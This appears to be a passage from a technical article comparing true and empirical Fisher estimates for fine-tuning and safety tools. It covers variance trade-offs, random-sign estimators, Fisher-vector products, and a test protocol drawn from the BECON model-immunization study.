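*HELENE* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning language models, cites the noise as a reason to return to observed labels, since sampling may rarely select a minority class. The concern is reasonable, but the paper also claims its estimate converges to the true diagonal of the Hessian as the batch grows. That is generally true only if the observed labels occur as often as the model predicts.

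### More examples or more labels?

A fixed number of backward passes can cover many examples with one sampled label each, or fewer examples with every label. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, split the variance into two parts. With $N$ inputs and $S$ sampled labels for each, the variance of a diagonal entry is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(V_{\text{input}} + \frac{V_{\text{label}}}{S}\Big) ,$$

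where $V_{\text{input}}$ is the variance of the exact value between inputs and $V_{\text{label}}$ is the average variance from drawing one label. An exact average over the labels removes the second part. But with $T$ backward passes and $C$ classes, it covers only $T/C$ inputs, so its variance is $C\,V_{\text{input}}/T$. Sampling one label per input gives $(V_{\text{input}}+V_{\text{label}})/T$. The exact method is therefore more accurate if

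$$(C-1)\,V_{\text{input}} < V_{\text{label}} .$$

In a two-class model that always has a confidence of 0.99, $V_{\text{label}}$ is at least 97 times $V_{\text{input}}$, however unevenly the examples depend on the weight. For the same number of passes, the exact method then has at most about a fiftieth of sampling's variance, which supports van de Ven's advice to use fewer examples before giving up exact labels. If the confidence is always 0.5, a single draw is exact, so sampling is better. Sampling is also nearly always better for a vocabulary of 100,000, because the exact method would cover only one token for every 100,000 that sampling covers.

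Soen and Sun point out that the label variance disappears as predictions become certain. This does not help a tool that compares weights, because the Fisher shrinks too. When confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the variance falls about tenfold but the square of the true Fisher value falls about 100-fold, so the relative error grows.

### Random signs instead of random labels

Sun avoids the rare draws by including every label in a single backward pass. For each example $n$ and each label $y$, the program draws a random sign $\xi_{n,y}$, either +1 or −1, and computes

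$$h(\theta) = \sum_n \sum_y \xi_{n,y}\,\sqrt{\bar p(y\mid x_n)}\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n) ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the model's probability, which the program treats as a constant when it differentiates. It then squares the gradient of $h$. Products of gradients from different labels or examples cancel on average because their signs are independent. What remains is each squared gradient multiplied by the model's probability, and dividing by the number of examples gives the diagonal of the true Fisher.

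The standard deviation of one such estimate is at most $\sqrt2$ times the true value, however confident the model is. If all batches contribute about equally, 200 backward passes reduce the relative error to 10%. Sampled labels can need nearly as few passes when the program combines gradients in batches. At a confidence of 0.99 with 64 examples per batch, they need about 350 passes, but those passes use more than 22,000 examples.

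Sun compared the random-sign estimate and the empirical Fisher with the exact diagonal on 128 batches of 64 examples. The table shows the average relative error per weight, where 1 means 100%:

| Model and task | Classes | Empirical Fisher | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on film reviews | 2 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on sentence inference | 3 | 53.9 | 0.16 |
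| Wav2Vec2, spoken commands, untrained output layer | 12 | 56.8 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT, encyclopedia topics, untrained output layer | 14 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, untrained output layer | 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The observed labels may not explain all of the difference. Both methods used one backward pass per batch, so the empirical Fisher was probably the batched version. Squaring the summed gradient of 64 examples can inflate a value by up to 64 times, which could be much of the reason for the errors above 50. The comparison still shows that a program can estimate the true diagonal to within about 20% as quickly as this version of the empirical one. Sun tested at most 100 classes, so the method's accuracy with a language model's full vocabulary is less certain.

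### Using the matrix without storing it

Some tools need the effect of the whole matrix on a particular direction, not a separate value for each weight. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) describes how to multiply the true Fisher by a vector $v$ in three steps:

1. Compute $u = J_n v$, the change in the network's outputs when the weights move along $v$.
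2. Multiply $u$ by the Fisher of the output probabilities.
3. Multiply the result by $J_n^\top$ to return to the space of weights, and average over the examples.

For softmax outputs with probabilities $\pi$, the second step multiplies each entry $u_k$ by $\pi_k$ and then subtracts $\pi_k\sum_j \pi_j u_j$. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses this formula to avoid building a matrix with a row and column for every token in the vocabulary. This averages over all labels, so none need to be sampled.

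According to earlier measurements cited by Dangel and colleagues, multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes two to four times as long as computing a gradient, and multiplying the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix by a vector is nearly twice as fast as using the Hessian. An iterative solver can use these products to compute influence functions, but it may converge slowly or not at all. The products are less useful for elastic weight consolidation, because recovering the diagonal exactly would take one product per weight.

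If the weight change $\delta$ is known, its Fisher score is even easier to compute. It needs only the first step, with $u_n = J_n\delta$:

$$\delta^\top F\delta = \frac1N\sum_n\Big[\sum_k \pi_{n,k}\,u_{n,k}^2 - \Big(\sum_k \pi_{n,k}\,u_{n,k}\Big)^2\Big] .$$

The bracketed expression is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. This calculation would give the overlap score from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* without observed labels or compressed gradients. If the fine-tuned model already exists, a developer can avoid the approximation by running both models on the same text and measuring the KL divergence between their predictions.

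### Testing whether the labels matter

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test of a safety tool with both kinds of label. Its method, BECON, changes a model before release so that later training on harmful data progresses slowly. BECON estimates curvature from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples. The theory requires labels sampled from the model, but the code uses the recorded harmful answers.

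They repeated the experiment with sampled labels, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, and found little difference in protection. Across three fine-tuning datasets, the harmfulness score of a seven-billion-parameter model differed by at most 1.7 points, and accuracy on the new task by at most 1.1. For comparison, the harmfulness score after an attack mixed with mathematics problems was 3.72 with BECON and 23.94 with ordinary safety training.

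This does not show that the two curvature estimates were similar. BECON also reduces the size of harmful gradients directly, which may provide much of the protection whatever the curvature estimate. A fuller test would have these steps:

1. **Change only the label source.** Use the same weights, inputs, approximation and training seeds for both versions. Compute the sampled version twice with different random draws to see how much it varies by chance.
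2. **Retune each version.** Choose the penalty strength or damping separately on validation data, with the same number of trials. If the best value is the largest or smallest tried, extend the range.
3. **Compare the values that the tool uses.** For a mask, measure how many of the selected weights are the same. For attribution, compare the top 20 examples if an auditor would read 20. For a penalty, also compare the ratios between importance values, because two penalties can rank the weights identically and still allow very different movements.
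4. **Add baselines.** Replace the matrix with the identity, which means a uniform penalty or plain gradient similarity. Also shuffle the importance values among the weights in each layer. Shuffling keeps the overall strength of the penalty but destroys any information about which weights matter.
5. **Check calibration on the same data.** Do this separately for groups such as refusals and ordinary answers.
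6. **Test the result by retraining or intervention.** Compare the final models, or change the selected weights and measure the effect.

A high rank correlation, such as the 0.998 in the grammar study by Dai and colleagues, is not enough for the third step. The overlap expected by chance also depends on the size of the lists. Two random selections of 1% of the weights share about 1% of their members, and two random selections of half the weights share about half.

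The calibration check needs no gradients. For one example with observed label $y$, the squared length of the residual is $1-2\pi_y+\sum_k\pi_k^2$, and its average over labels sampled from the model's predictions is $1-\sum_k\pi_k^2$. Dividing the total of the first quantity over all examples by the total of the second gives a ratio that should be close to 1 if the model is calibrated. A ratio of 1 is evidence of calibration but not proof, because errors in different groups can cancel.

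The last step depends on the tool. For attribution, researchers can remove the highest-ranked examples under each matrix, retrain, and compare the results with those from removing random examples. For unlearning, they can compare the unlearned model with a model retrained without the forget set. For safety-critical weights, they can change the selected weights and, separately, an equal number of random weights by the same total amount, then test refusals and ordinary skills after each change.

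These tests may need many runs to detect a small effect. Van de Ven found a gap of 1.63 percentage points between the exact and empirical Fisher, using 30 runs of each. If the true gap is that large and the runs are independent, an experiment would need about 90 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed.

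### Interpreting and reporting the results

The rankings and the final performance can lead to different conclusions:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Same rankings and same performance | The labels hardly matter for this model and data |
| Same rankings as the identity matrix | Damping has made the matrix inactive, or curvature varies little |
| Different rankings but same performance | The tool tolerates ranking errors, or the test is too coarse |
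| True Fisher performs better after retuning | The labels probably matter for this tool |
| Empirical Fisher performs better after retuning | Its weighting suits the task, or the true Fisher estimate is too noisy |
| Neither performs better than shuffled values | The importance values add nothing useful |

If two sampled versions of the Fisher differ from each other as much as they differ from the empirical version, the developer needs more draws before concluding anything about the labels. Better results with the empirical Fisher would not show that it estimates curvature better.

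A report should state where the labels came from and whether the code squared gradients per token, sequence or batch. It should also give the number of examples and label draws, the data source, the approximation, the damping, and the range of penalty strengths tried. For example, "diagonal true Fisher, one label drawn per token, gradients squared per sequence, 500 refusals written by the model" fits in a methods section, and another team could see from it what to compute.
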